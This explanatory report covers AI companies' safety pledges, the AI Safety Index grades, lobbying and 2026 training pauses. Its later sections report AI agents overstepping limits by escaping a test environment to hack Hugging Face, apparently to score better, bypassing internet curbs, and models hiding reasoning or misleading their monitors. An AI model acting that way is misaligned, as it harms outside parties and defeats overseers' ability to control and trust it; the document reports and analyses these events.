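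Anthropic accepted a heavy penalty to keep its bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare, but it has little way of knowing how the military uses Claude. The Index's reviewers criticised it over a reported link to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which reportedly killed around 120 children. When reporters asked Amodei about the company's possible role, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used Claude. He said the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a person had made the final decision.

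### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute published its fourth AI Safety Index in July 2026. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Each reviewer gave each company a grade for each area they assessed and decided how much each indicator should count. The Institute averaged the grades. The table shows the overall results and the results for two of the areas.

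| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

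The Institute gives OpenAI a C+ in one place in its report, but a C+ requires a score of 2.3. "Existential safety" covers each company's plans for controlling systems at least as capable as people.

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally". One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Stuart Russell, a member of the panel, is quoted in the Future of Life Institute's online summary as saying that companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". But the companies have written only that they may proceed if competitors do.

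The Institute is a campaigner as well as the publisher. It organised the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 superintelligence statement, and in February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed the 2025 statement. Russell helped with the text of the pause letter, and David Krueger, another reviewer, initiated the 2023 statement on extinction. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the panel includes several people with strong concerns about advanced AI.

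A panel with more sceptics might have given the companies higher grades. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. It also acknowledges that it relies mainly on company disclosures and cannot verify the companies' claims. The finding about pause pledges is more reliable than the grades because anyone can compare the old and new texts.

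Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the Index penalises companies that publish their model weights. Its customers decide how to adapt and deploy its models, and can build in the safety controls they need. The company also thinks it is risky to let a few firms decide in private what is safe for everyone. The complaint is fair for indicators such as protection against fine-tuning, which a company gives up by publishing weights. But Meta wrote a safety framework while releasing open models, so the complaint does not explain why Mistral has not published one. Testing before release is also more important for open models, because a developer cannot recall weights once others have copied them.

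Max Tegmark told Axios that the Institute's survey of companies was "already having an impact in internal discussions". As evidence, he said that more than half the companies had answered it, after showing little or no interest at first. "It shows that they care," he said. But answering a survey takes little effort, and participation has not been growing lately. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, reported that five companies took part in the previous edition. Five did so again in July, when xAI failed to submit answers.

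Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a fuller framework, but approaching American and European compliance deadlines explain this better than Tegmark's claim does. The reviewers noted that companies were updating their frameworks as those deadlines neared. Tegmark may be right about discussions inside the companies, but no decision has been publicly traced to them, so his claim is unverified.

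### Promises that companies kept

Anthropic's activation of its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 remains the clearest case of a company accepting a burden to follow its own framework. It has kept smaller promises too. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for any future model that clearly surpassed that model, and it published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic's policy history also lists lapses that outsiders would probably not have discovered. In 2024, for example, the company finished a round of tests three days late and left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

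The new policy relies on public goals that Anthropic does not treat as hard commitments. Anthropic has met several so far. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company completed an automated method of finding ways around its safeguards, nearly three months before the target date. Anthropic set this goal and judged the result itself.

OpenAI kept a safety promise in August 2026, when its tests showed that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's framework. It stopped internal work on Astra until that work met stricter controls, Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said that staff could not proceed for "as long as it takes", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked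 startup*. The decision was also a response to a break-in the month before, when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

Rodriguez reports that outside testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, partly because the model could often recognise when it was being tested, and that the company released it anyway. OpenAI had stopped work because of its framework, but it decided on its own when it had done enough to resume.

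Companies sometimes showed restraint that had little to do with their written promises. In spring 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, from general release, although its scaling policy had no threshold for hacking. On 30 November it went further and paused the general release of new advanced models, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei presented such steps as an early, voluntary version of the legislation he was proposing, not as something his company's policy required. They show that a company can act more cautiously than its written rules require, so weakening a rule does not prove that the company will behave worse.

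### Bad faith or learning?

A company may change a safety promise because it has learned something or because it no longer wants the burden of keeping it. The new wording can look the same in both cases, so other evidence is needed to tell which reason applied.

Competition was not a new reason for Anthropic to drop its pledge. The company had competitors in 2023, and earlier versions of its policy already allowed it to loosen its rules if others behaved recklessly. Anthropic did learn that its tests could give ambiguous results, but that did not require dropping the pledge. A company that can't tell whether a model is dangerous could also decide to pause when in doubt. Anthropic took roughly that view when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards without proof that they were needed.

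Companies also invite suspicion when they loosen a rule just before it applies. On 14 May 2025, eight days before the ASL-3 safeguards took effect, Anthropic removed all sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security had to withstand. Previously it had excluded only some insiders working for foreign states. It argued that theft by a few employees was not a major route to the harms it feared. This may be correct, but it was just as true when the company wrote the stricter rule. Similarly, the harder requirements were no longer remote when Anthropic dropped the pause pledge. Two weeks earlier, it had admitted that confidently ruling out that its models had reached its threshold for automated AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult".

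Openness counts in a company's favour. Anthropic published its reasons, kept the old versions online and accepted the criticism that followed. OpenAI never announced that it had abandoned the 20 percent pledge, and the public learned of it from departing staff and reporters. OpenAI's silence is much closer to bad faith, though its leaders may have meant the promise when they made it and then given the chips to products one request at a time.

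A company that tightens some of its rules and loosens others seems to be learning, since one that only wanted fewer constraints would loosen them every time. Anthropic did both in 2026. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body without a financial stake in the company, the power to approve outside reviewers. In July it cut the number of employees entitled to see fully unredacted risk reports from all regular staff with clearance to at least 200, citing the sensitivity of the information.

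Private records from the time would be better evidence than any of this, but lawsuits and leaks rarely produce them. A more practical test of the newer, conditional promises is whether a company is trying to bring the conditions about. A company that says it would pause if others did could publish what evidence would satisfy it, let outsiders verify its own conduct and support laws that bind everyone. The Index's reviewers found that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. Anthropic does better. It has begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei's proposed law would limit the speed of development for every frontier developer. But in July the Institute noted that none of the companies calling for a conditional pause had specified what would trigger it, what would end it or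 who would decide.

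## Why do company leaders resist outside pressure?

Leaders who refuse to slow down, or who offer to slow down only if others do, nearly always blame their competitors. An example with invented numbers shows why a company can believe a slowdown would be better for everyone and still keep training.

### Two companies, then three

Alder and Birch share a market worth $24 billion a year. Each has to decide whether to train a more powerful model or pause for a year to work on safety. If both make the same choice, they sell $12 billion each. If only one trains, its better model brings in $20 billion and leaves the other with $4 billion. Training also makes a serious accident more likely, and an accident would hurt the whole industry. Suppose each company that trains adds enough risk to cost every company $2 billion on average. The table shows what each ends up with, in billions of dollars, ignoring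 the cost of training itself.

| | Birch pauses | Birch trains |
|---|---|---|
| Alder pauses | Alder 12, Birch 12 | Alder 2, Birch 18 |
| Alder trains | Alder 18, Birch 2 | Alder 8, Birch 8 |

If Birch pauses, Alder gets $18 billion by training and $12 billion by pausing. If Birch trains, Alder gets $8 billion by training and $2 billion by pausing. Alder is $6 billion better off training whatever Birch does, and Birch reasons the same way. So both train and get $8 billion each, although each would have gotten $12 billion if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

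Now Alder commits to pause as long as Birch does and to resume if Birch trains. If Alder can see what Birch is doing, Birch gets 12 if both pause and 8 if both train, so it pauses. If Alder can't see, Birch can announce a pause, train in secret and get 18. Alder expects this and keeps training. Inspectors could solve the problem without being perfect, but they would need a better than 60 percent chance of catching Birch early enough for Alder to resume without loss. At 50 percent, cheating would still bring Birch 13 on average, more than the 12 it gets when both pause.

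Then a third company, Cedar, enters the market, makes no promise and trains. Companies that train now share $20 billion in sales, and companies that pause share $4 billion. If Alder and Birch both pause, each sells $2 billion but loses $2 billion to the risk Cedar creates. If they train too, each of the three companies sells $8 billion, loses $6 billion to the risk and keeps $2 billion. Alder and Birch therefore do better by training, even if they trust each other completely. All three would keep $8 billion each if they all paused, so an agreement is still worth having, but only if Cedar joins or is too far behind to win customers within the year.

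Outsiders could change these results with a law that fined companies more than $6 billion for training, which would make pausing the better choice for both Alder and Birch. Without a law, outsiders would have to change what the leaders believe about the risk. Alder's leaders would pause alone if they decided that accidents from their own training would cost the company more than $8 billion, or if they counted the public's losses as their own and the total came to that much. Open letters mostly attempt this kind of persuasion, which is why the disagreement over how dangerous AI is matters as much as the competition.

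### How close are the rivals?

Rodriguez argues that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over its customers, investors and researchers. She expects this competitive pressure to grow as AI does more of the research. If OpenAI paused for a month today, its competitors would gain about a month. If a competitor had AI that could do all the work of a research team, with thousands of copies running day and night, it might gain several months in the same time.

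In the example, if a company training alone won the whole $24 billion, secret training would bring Birch $22 billion instead of $18 billion, and inspectors would have to catch it more than 71 percent of the time. An agreement would be harder to enforce later than now, which is a reason to make one early. OpenAI says its agents already do about three days of work for each day its human researchers work. But three days of an agent's work need not mean three days of progress, and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement was not happening yet.

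Companies have survived short delays so far. GPT-4 still led the field after OpenAI's six-month delay, though OpenAI had fewer serious rivals then. In August 2026, OpenAI held up its largest training run for a few weeks to tighten security. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but OpenAI still released Astra soon afterwards. A company that is three months ahead can wait nearly three months and still be first, so having rivals only months behind is a good reason not to stop alone for a year, but a poor reason to refuse a delay of a few weeks.

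### Chinese developers

AI companies often cite competition from China as a reason to resist outside pressure. In August 2025 OpenAI (2025) urged California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to bring the state's AI rules into line with federal and international standards. It compared AI to the Space Race and warned that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey American state laws and would benefit if those laws slowed their competitors.

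The worry about Chinese competition has become more realistic since then. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* describes the shock in July 2026 when Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone could download, reached frontier-level performance. A pause that covered only American companies would not have stopped its developer, Moonshot AI.

The argument that regulation would help China catch up is much weaker against most of the rules that companies have opposed. Having to publish a safety plan and report accidents barely slows a developer. Chinese developers may also depend partly on American progress. Amodei wants tighter controls on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. If he is right that distillation helps Chinese companies, faster American progress also gives them better models to copy, and American companies would lose some of the lead they are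 racing to keep.

The industry has not acted as though it agreed on the threat from China. Amodei wants to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia lobbied for months to sell them, and that in December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Nvidia has since halted those shipments. OpenAI's emphasis has also changed. In September 2026 Lehane wrote that a technical lead would matter little if people did not trust the technology enough to adopt it, and that strong safeguards were part of American leadership.

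### Customers, researchers and investors

Most business customers are a long way from needing a better model. A column in The National reports that 88 percent of organisations in one survey used AI somewhere in 2025, but that the use of AI agents was in single-digit percentages in almost every business function, and that generative AI accounted for only 5.7 percent of American working hours by that August. The column concludes that companies would have plenty to do even if frontier development paused tomorrow. That seems right if every developer paused. If only one did, its customers could easily switch to a rival's better model, whether or not they needed it.

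The fear of losing researchers gives leaders reasons both to resist outside pressure and to yield to it. Some researchers would leave a company that stopped building new models, but others leave partly over safety, as Anthropic's founders did. Semafor published messages from autumn 2026 in which OpenAI employees warned their managers that the company's political activity might drive talented staff to Anthropic, which they saw as stricter about safety.

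Investors are hard to satisfy. In November 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI expected to end the year with annualised revenue above $20 billion and had commitments to spend about $1.4 trillion on computing over eight years. Those commitments average $175 billion a year, nearly nine times its revenue at the time. OpenAI therefore needs its sales to grow very fast, and it must persuade investors each year that they will. Nvidia sells many of the chips, and its market value rose from about $1.2 trillion at the end of 2023 to about $6 trillion in October 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

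AI shares fell around the world on the Monday after leaders called for a slower pace in September 2026, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Yet ten weeks after Amodei published his call, investors valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion. They may have assumed that no slowdown would happen, or that one covering every company would protect the leading companies' positions. A chief executive can evidently advocate a slowdown without frightening investors away. Slowing down alone would test investors' support more severely, and some leaders would be freer than others to try it. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so shareholders could sell their shares but could not remove him.

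### "It's coming anyway"

A long-standing argument for building dangerous technology is that someone worse would otherwise build it first. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman emailed Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. Since it would happen anyway, he thought someone other than Google should do it first. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, so it is good evidence of what Altman told a prospective partner privately.

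Anthropic calls its work a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers focused on safety should be at the frontier. Musk founded xAI in 2023 because he distrusted both OpenAI and Google. The founders of both companies distrusted the existing developers, and each company they started gave the others another competitor to worry about. These companies can't all be the safest, and their founders' faith in themselves has made the technology arrive sooner.

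The claim may still be true of one of them. The AI Safety Index's reviewers put Anthropic well ahead of xAI, a gap that would matter if one of the two had to lead. But they also gave low grades to Anthropic's plans for controlling highly capable systems, so being safer than xAI does not make it safe for Anthropic to continue.

Leaders also disagree about who can be trusted with powerful AI. In July 2026 Zuckerberg wrote that the danger was control by a few companies and governments, and that spreading powerful AI widely would guard against it. Amodei wanted mandatory testing before release. An outsider who asks both of them to slow down is therefore addressing people with different fears.

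### Is competition an excuse?

Critics suspect that leaders would keep going even without rivals, and the example suggests a way to check. Competition explains why Alder will not pause alone, but it gives Alder no reason to oppose a law that makes everyone pause, because the law would leave Alder with 12 instead of 8. A leader who keeps going only because of rivals should therefore welcome rules that bind all competitors, and resisting such rules suggests that the leader is using competition as an excuse.

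Some companies have accepted losses for the sake of caution. OpenAI did so with its August delay, and Anthropic lost government business by refusing the Pentagon's terms. These decisions are hard to explain if safety is only talk. They also weaken the excuse that competition prevents caution, because a company that can absorb such losses has more freedom than its leaders usually admit. The companies' actions on legislation are a better guide to how they would use that freedom.

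### Lobbying against the bills

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, proposed Senate Bill 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and the state could have sued a developer whose model caused a catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that such rules should come from Congress.

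Competition between American companies can't explain this opposition, since the bill would have applied to any developer doing business in California. Liability may explain it better, because the bill would have let the state sue developers, which a voluntary framework does not. Anthropic asked for changes, including much narrower state powers to act before any harm occurred. Wiener made some of them, and Amodei then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill, but Newsom vetoed it that September.

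The next year House Republicans passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Amodei called it "far too blunt an instrument" in a newspaper article quoted in Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push*, and the Senate removed it. Meanwhile Wiener had written Senate Bill 53, a milder successor to his earlier bill. In its August 2025 letter OpenAI asked California to treat a company as compliant if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the EU's code of practice. OpenAI had done both, so it would have qualified for the exemption, which it presented as a way to avoid duplication.

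Spending on lobbying has grown quickly. Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to Financial Times figures in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). From July to September, Anthropic spent another $2.11 million and OpenAI another $1.53 million, a record quarter for both. Meta spent far more, nearly $6 million between April and June alone, according to the watchdog group Issue One.

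Lobbying totals are a poor guide to which policies a company wants. Anthropic outspent OpenAI while supporting more regulation, and it disclosed lobbying on export controls and child safety as well as data centres' electricity costs. OpenAI's lobbyists discussed protection from antitrust law for competitors who share information. Such protection could help a cartel, but rivals would also need something like it to check one another's conduct during a pause in AI development.

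### Money for candidates

Two political funding networks spent heavily on the 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future wants light federal rules, and Public First wants stricter ones. The table combines figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* and Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
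|---|---|---|
| Large donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their firm, $50 million; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Anthropic, at least $40 million |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Alex Bores's primary in New York | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

The success rates are not comparable, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, was its most prominent target, and he lost. Other investments went badly, including over $2 million spent supporting Byron Donalds in Florida, who then endorsed state AI rules that its funders opposed.

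The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman donates $25 million to Trump's MAGA Inc* reports that Brockman, OpenAI's president, also gave $25 million to Donald Trump's political fund in 2025. OpenAI says the Brockmans' gift to Leading the Future was personal, but his staff blamed the company for it. After the defeat of Bores, they protested so strongly that he dropped a second gift of $25 million. Representative Greg Casar, who had urged Democrats to refuse the group's money, announced that "the pressure is working". In an internal message quoted in Truthout's *Reject AI Billionaire Cash, Progressive Caucus Leader Casar Tells Democrats*, Brockman told employees that the group reflected on the company and had become a distraction "for people here". This suggests that he was responding to them, though Casar's campaign may have given them more to be embarrassed about.

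### Subpoenas to critics

OpenAI went further against some small nonprofits. Encode, which had three full-time staff, had helped draft Senate Bill 53 and criticised OpenAI's restructuring. In August 2025 OpenAI served the nonprofit with a subpoena, a legal demand for documents. OpenAI also served one on Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, whom a sheriff's deputy visited at home.

OpenAI used its lawsuit with Musk to make these demands. Kwon said Encode had sided with Musk in the case and OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were behind its critics. That was a reasonable question about a group that had intervened in the case. But Calvin says the company also asked for his communications about Senate Bill 53 with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, the watchdog that had tracked companies' Seoul promises, received a similar demand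 covering journalists, legislators and other advocacy groups. Both men deny that Musk funded them. Johnston said he would happily have answered a simple question about it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

Kwon's explanation does not easily account for the breadth of the demands. A list of donors would have revealed any hidden funder, while conversations with legislators about a transparency bill could have done so only by accident. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, criticised the subpoenas publicly, "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career", and warned against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". If OpenAI hoped to stop the bill, it failed, because Newsom signed it in September. The subpoenas were a small burden for OpenAI, but Calvin called the episode the most stressful of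 his professional life, and other small groups will have noticed the difference.

### The turn in 2026

By the summer of 2026 OpenAI was asking for regulation. In June it proposed a federal framework that would build on state laws. In August, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen Senate Bill 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing. On 9 September Lehane called for mandatory national rules and endorsed four more California bills, on outside assessors, auditors, children's chatbots and the screening of synthetic DNA. He admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them before, and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities.

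The circumstances suggest that the company changed its mind. In 2025 it had asked to be excused from a much weaker law. Now it had just learned that its own models could attack another firm, and the monitoring it wanted California to require was close to what it had begun doing at considerable expense.

OpenAI endorsed the four California bills only after the legislature had passed them all and a day after Newsom had signed two of them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. OpenAI also risked little by asking Congress for a law, since Trump had suggested he would not sign new rules and mocked the idea of industry leaders asking for regulation that could bankrupt them. Charlie Blaettler, whose group opposes Leading the Future, thinks that some leaders "pay lip service to regulation because they realize where public opinion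 is".

Some also suspect that OpenAI wants rules that smaller competitors can't afford, but a more plausible commercial motive is to have one predictable federal law, in terms it helped to write, instead of several state ones. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the rules could create a "moat", though he added that the safeguards might also be necessary. OpenAI had argued in 2025 that large firms could absorb such costs and young ones often could not. But Senate Bill 53 puts its main duties on companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, and Lehane wanted national rules to cover only a handful of well-resourced laboratories, so smaller competitors would be largely exempt.

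Anthropic moved partly in the opposite direction. It had endorsed Senate Bill 53 before the bill became law, and in June 2026 it said that without a strong federal law, states should keep full authority to legislate. In October, Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The table compares this draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. The comparison draws on WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* and an assessment by Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI.

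| | FRONTIER Act (July) | Anthropic's draft (October) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | The commerce secretary | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
| When | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping control |
| Officials' power to write detailed rules | Very strong | Almost none |
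| Outside assessors | Licensed by the government | Registered with it, employed continuously, with better access to information |
| State safety laws | Moves them to federal level | Overrides rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports |

The thresholds in Anthropic's draft bill resemble those in California's Senate Bill 53, which define the risks a company has to plan for, but the draft uses them to define when the government may step in. Officials therefore probably could not have blocked a model for an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* (thezvi) that Anthropic was more afraid that the government would enforce rules against Anthropic than that it would be unable to enforce them against everyone. He also objected to the draft's timing, just before a new Congress would replace a Republican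 one.

Bullock was kinder, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other developers had offered, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He thought a company might sensibly want a judge involved if it feared a president who disliked it. Anthropic had reason for that fear. The administration had excluded it from Pentagon contracts and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. That fear justifies involving a judge but not the override of state laws, which would have removed a protection the president does not control. At the time, Anthropic was also the largest known donor to a group that campaigned against such overrides.

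Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that some members of Congress would not pass a bill without limits on the states. He wrote that overrides of state law should be narrow and that Anthropic would revise its wording to leave the states a larger role in matters such as shutting down a model. Anthropic quickly promised to change the document in response to outside criticism, but it had not yet published the new text when Cimino wrote.

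The Democrats won majorities in both houses in the November elections. Trahan began reworking the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws weaker than the federal one and to require audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December. Both companies have already given reasons to support her version. Lehane promised to back serious bills "even when they are not exactly what we would have designed", and Cimino said overrides should be "scalpel-like".

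## Why did leaders who had rejected a pause later slow some of their work?

Neither Sam Altman nor Dario Amodei signed the 2023 pause letter, and Amodei still calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Yet between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back training and releases, and both men asked for industry-wide limits. Break-ins by the companies' own AI agents explain OpenAI's decisions well but Anthropic's less well. Outside researchers seem to have shaped some of the measures, but there is little sign that they persuaded either company to slow down.

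### A warning, a break-in and a petition

On 4 June Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an essay about AI systems that help build their successors. According to a summary by Fudan University, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged in May, up from single digits before early 2025. Engineers were merging about eight times as much code each quarter as in 2024, though that does not mean progress was eight times faster.

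Anthropic warned that the world had no means of deliberately slowing this process, and said it would slow down if its rivals did. Marchers wanted every leader to accept the same condition. A programmer who uses Claude and writes the blog Tech Trenches called Anthropic's pledge one "that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". In the same month, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that every frontier developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator.

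In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to do better on the cybersecurity test they were taking. METR investigated and reported that about 700 agents had taken part. OpenAI said it had shut down the unreleased research model involved.

At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had entered other organisations' systems during tests. It later described four such models. An error had left a test environment connected to the internet, and the models' sessions lasted 10 to 34 hours. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company found no evidence that these models had coordinated with one another or tried to evade human oversight.

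On 28 July employees of the leading companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI capabilities might soon grow faster than anyone could understand or control, and that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

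The statement had 1,134 signatures at launch, and OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed it, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety.

*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support. They did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of them and said "they don't want a pause".

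### What OpenAI and Anthropic held back

The table lists the main slowdowns that the two companies disclosed or the press reported. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, rewarding it for completing tasks. Alignment means getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend.

| When (2026) | Company | What it held back | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and its largest planned training run until 28 August | Stricter controls after the Hugging Face break-in |
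| August | Anthropic | Some cybersecurity evaluations and riskier training environments | Its own models' access to outside systems |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Safety and security work |
| September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| October | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, from November to at least January | Security of model weights, and alignment |
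| November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Better detection of misuse needed |
| November | Anthropic | Use of a new frontier model to improve later ones, for 14 days after training | Time to study the model first |

Reports differ on what prompted OpenAI's September pause. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes the pause to an agent that got past limits on its internet access on 20 September. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. In both accounts, OpenAI was reacting to what its own models had done. OpenAI later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

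Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had released the earlier Astra that month, so this was an improvement to a product it was already selling.

### Amodei's September essay

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. Four days later, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that two things had convinced him that AI developers must slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build the next ones. The second was that the Hugging Face agents had attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

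Amodei also explained why he had not wanted a pause in 2023. The models of that time, he said, were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers would have learned little from them. He compared slowing down then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk because researchers have models worth studying. This is a fair point about technical research, but the pause letter's signatories also wanted time to write shared safety rules and arrange outside audits. Neither required stronger models, and Amodei was asking for both in 2026.

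He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives independent evaluators lasting access close to an employee's, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

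Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and Altman committed OpenAI to it within a day, according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). The second step needs government help, partly because competitors that agree to limit their work may break antitrust law.

Embedded evaluators were a smaller change for Anthropic than the announcement suggested. According to Tech Trenches, METR had been working inside the company since 12 August, a month before the essay. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had access similar to an employee's since mid-October. On 5 November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that about 80 percent of the speed-up probably came from the company's own use of AI. Anthropic redacted most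 of the evidence METR found most informative.

Mowshowitz thinks that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access it promised, because both have intellectual property to protect. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues against Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, on the grounds that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish them, while METR can embarrass Anthropic but cannot fine it.

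### The prospectus and the November texts

On 26 October Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. In it, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect its weights and intellectual property from theft, and warned investors that such delays could reduce its revenue and leave it behind competitors. The company also warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

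In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that Anthropic would not slow the frontier on its own beyond letting in evaluators. He also found that its business plan relied on AI helping to build better AI, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals otherwise. The delay was an exception to the first conclusion, but a plan that depends on faster AI research limits how long such a delay can last.

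On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described debates inside the two companies, citing more than two dozen sources. Many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely, and some wanted to stop training new ones. The sources said some models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations for the people monitoring them. Staff with direct knowledge of the risks feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

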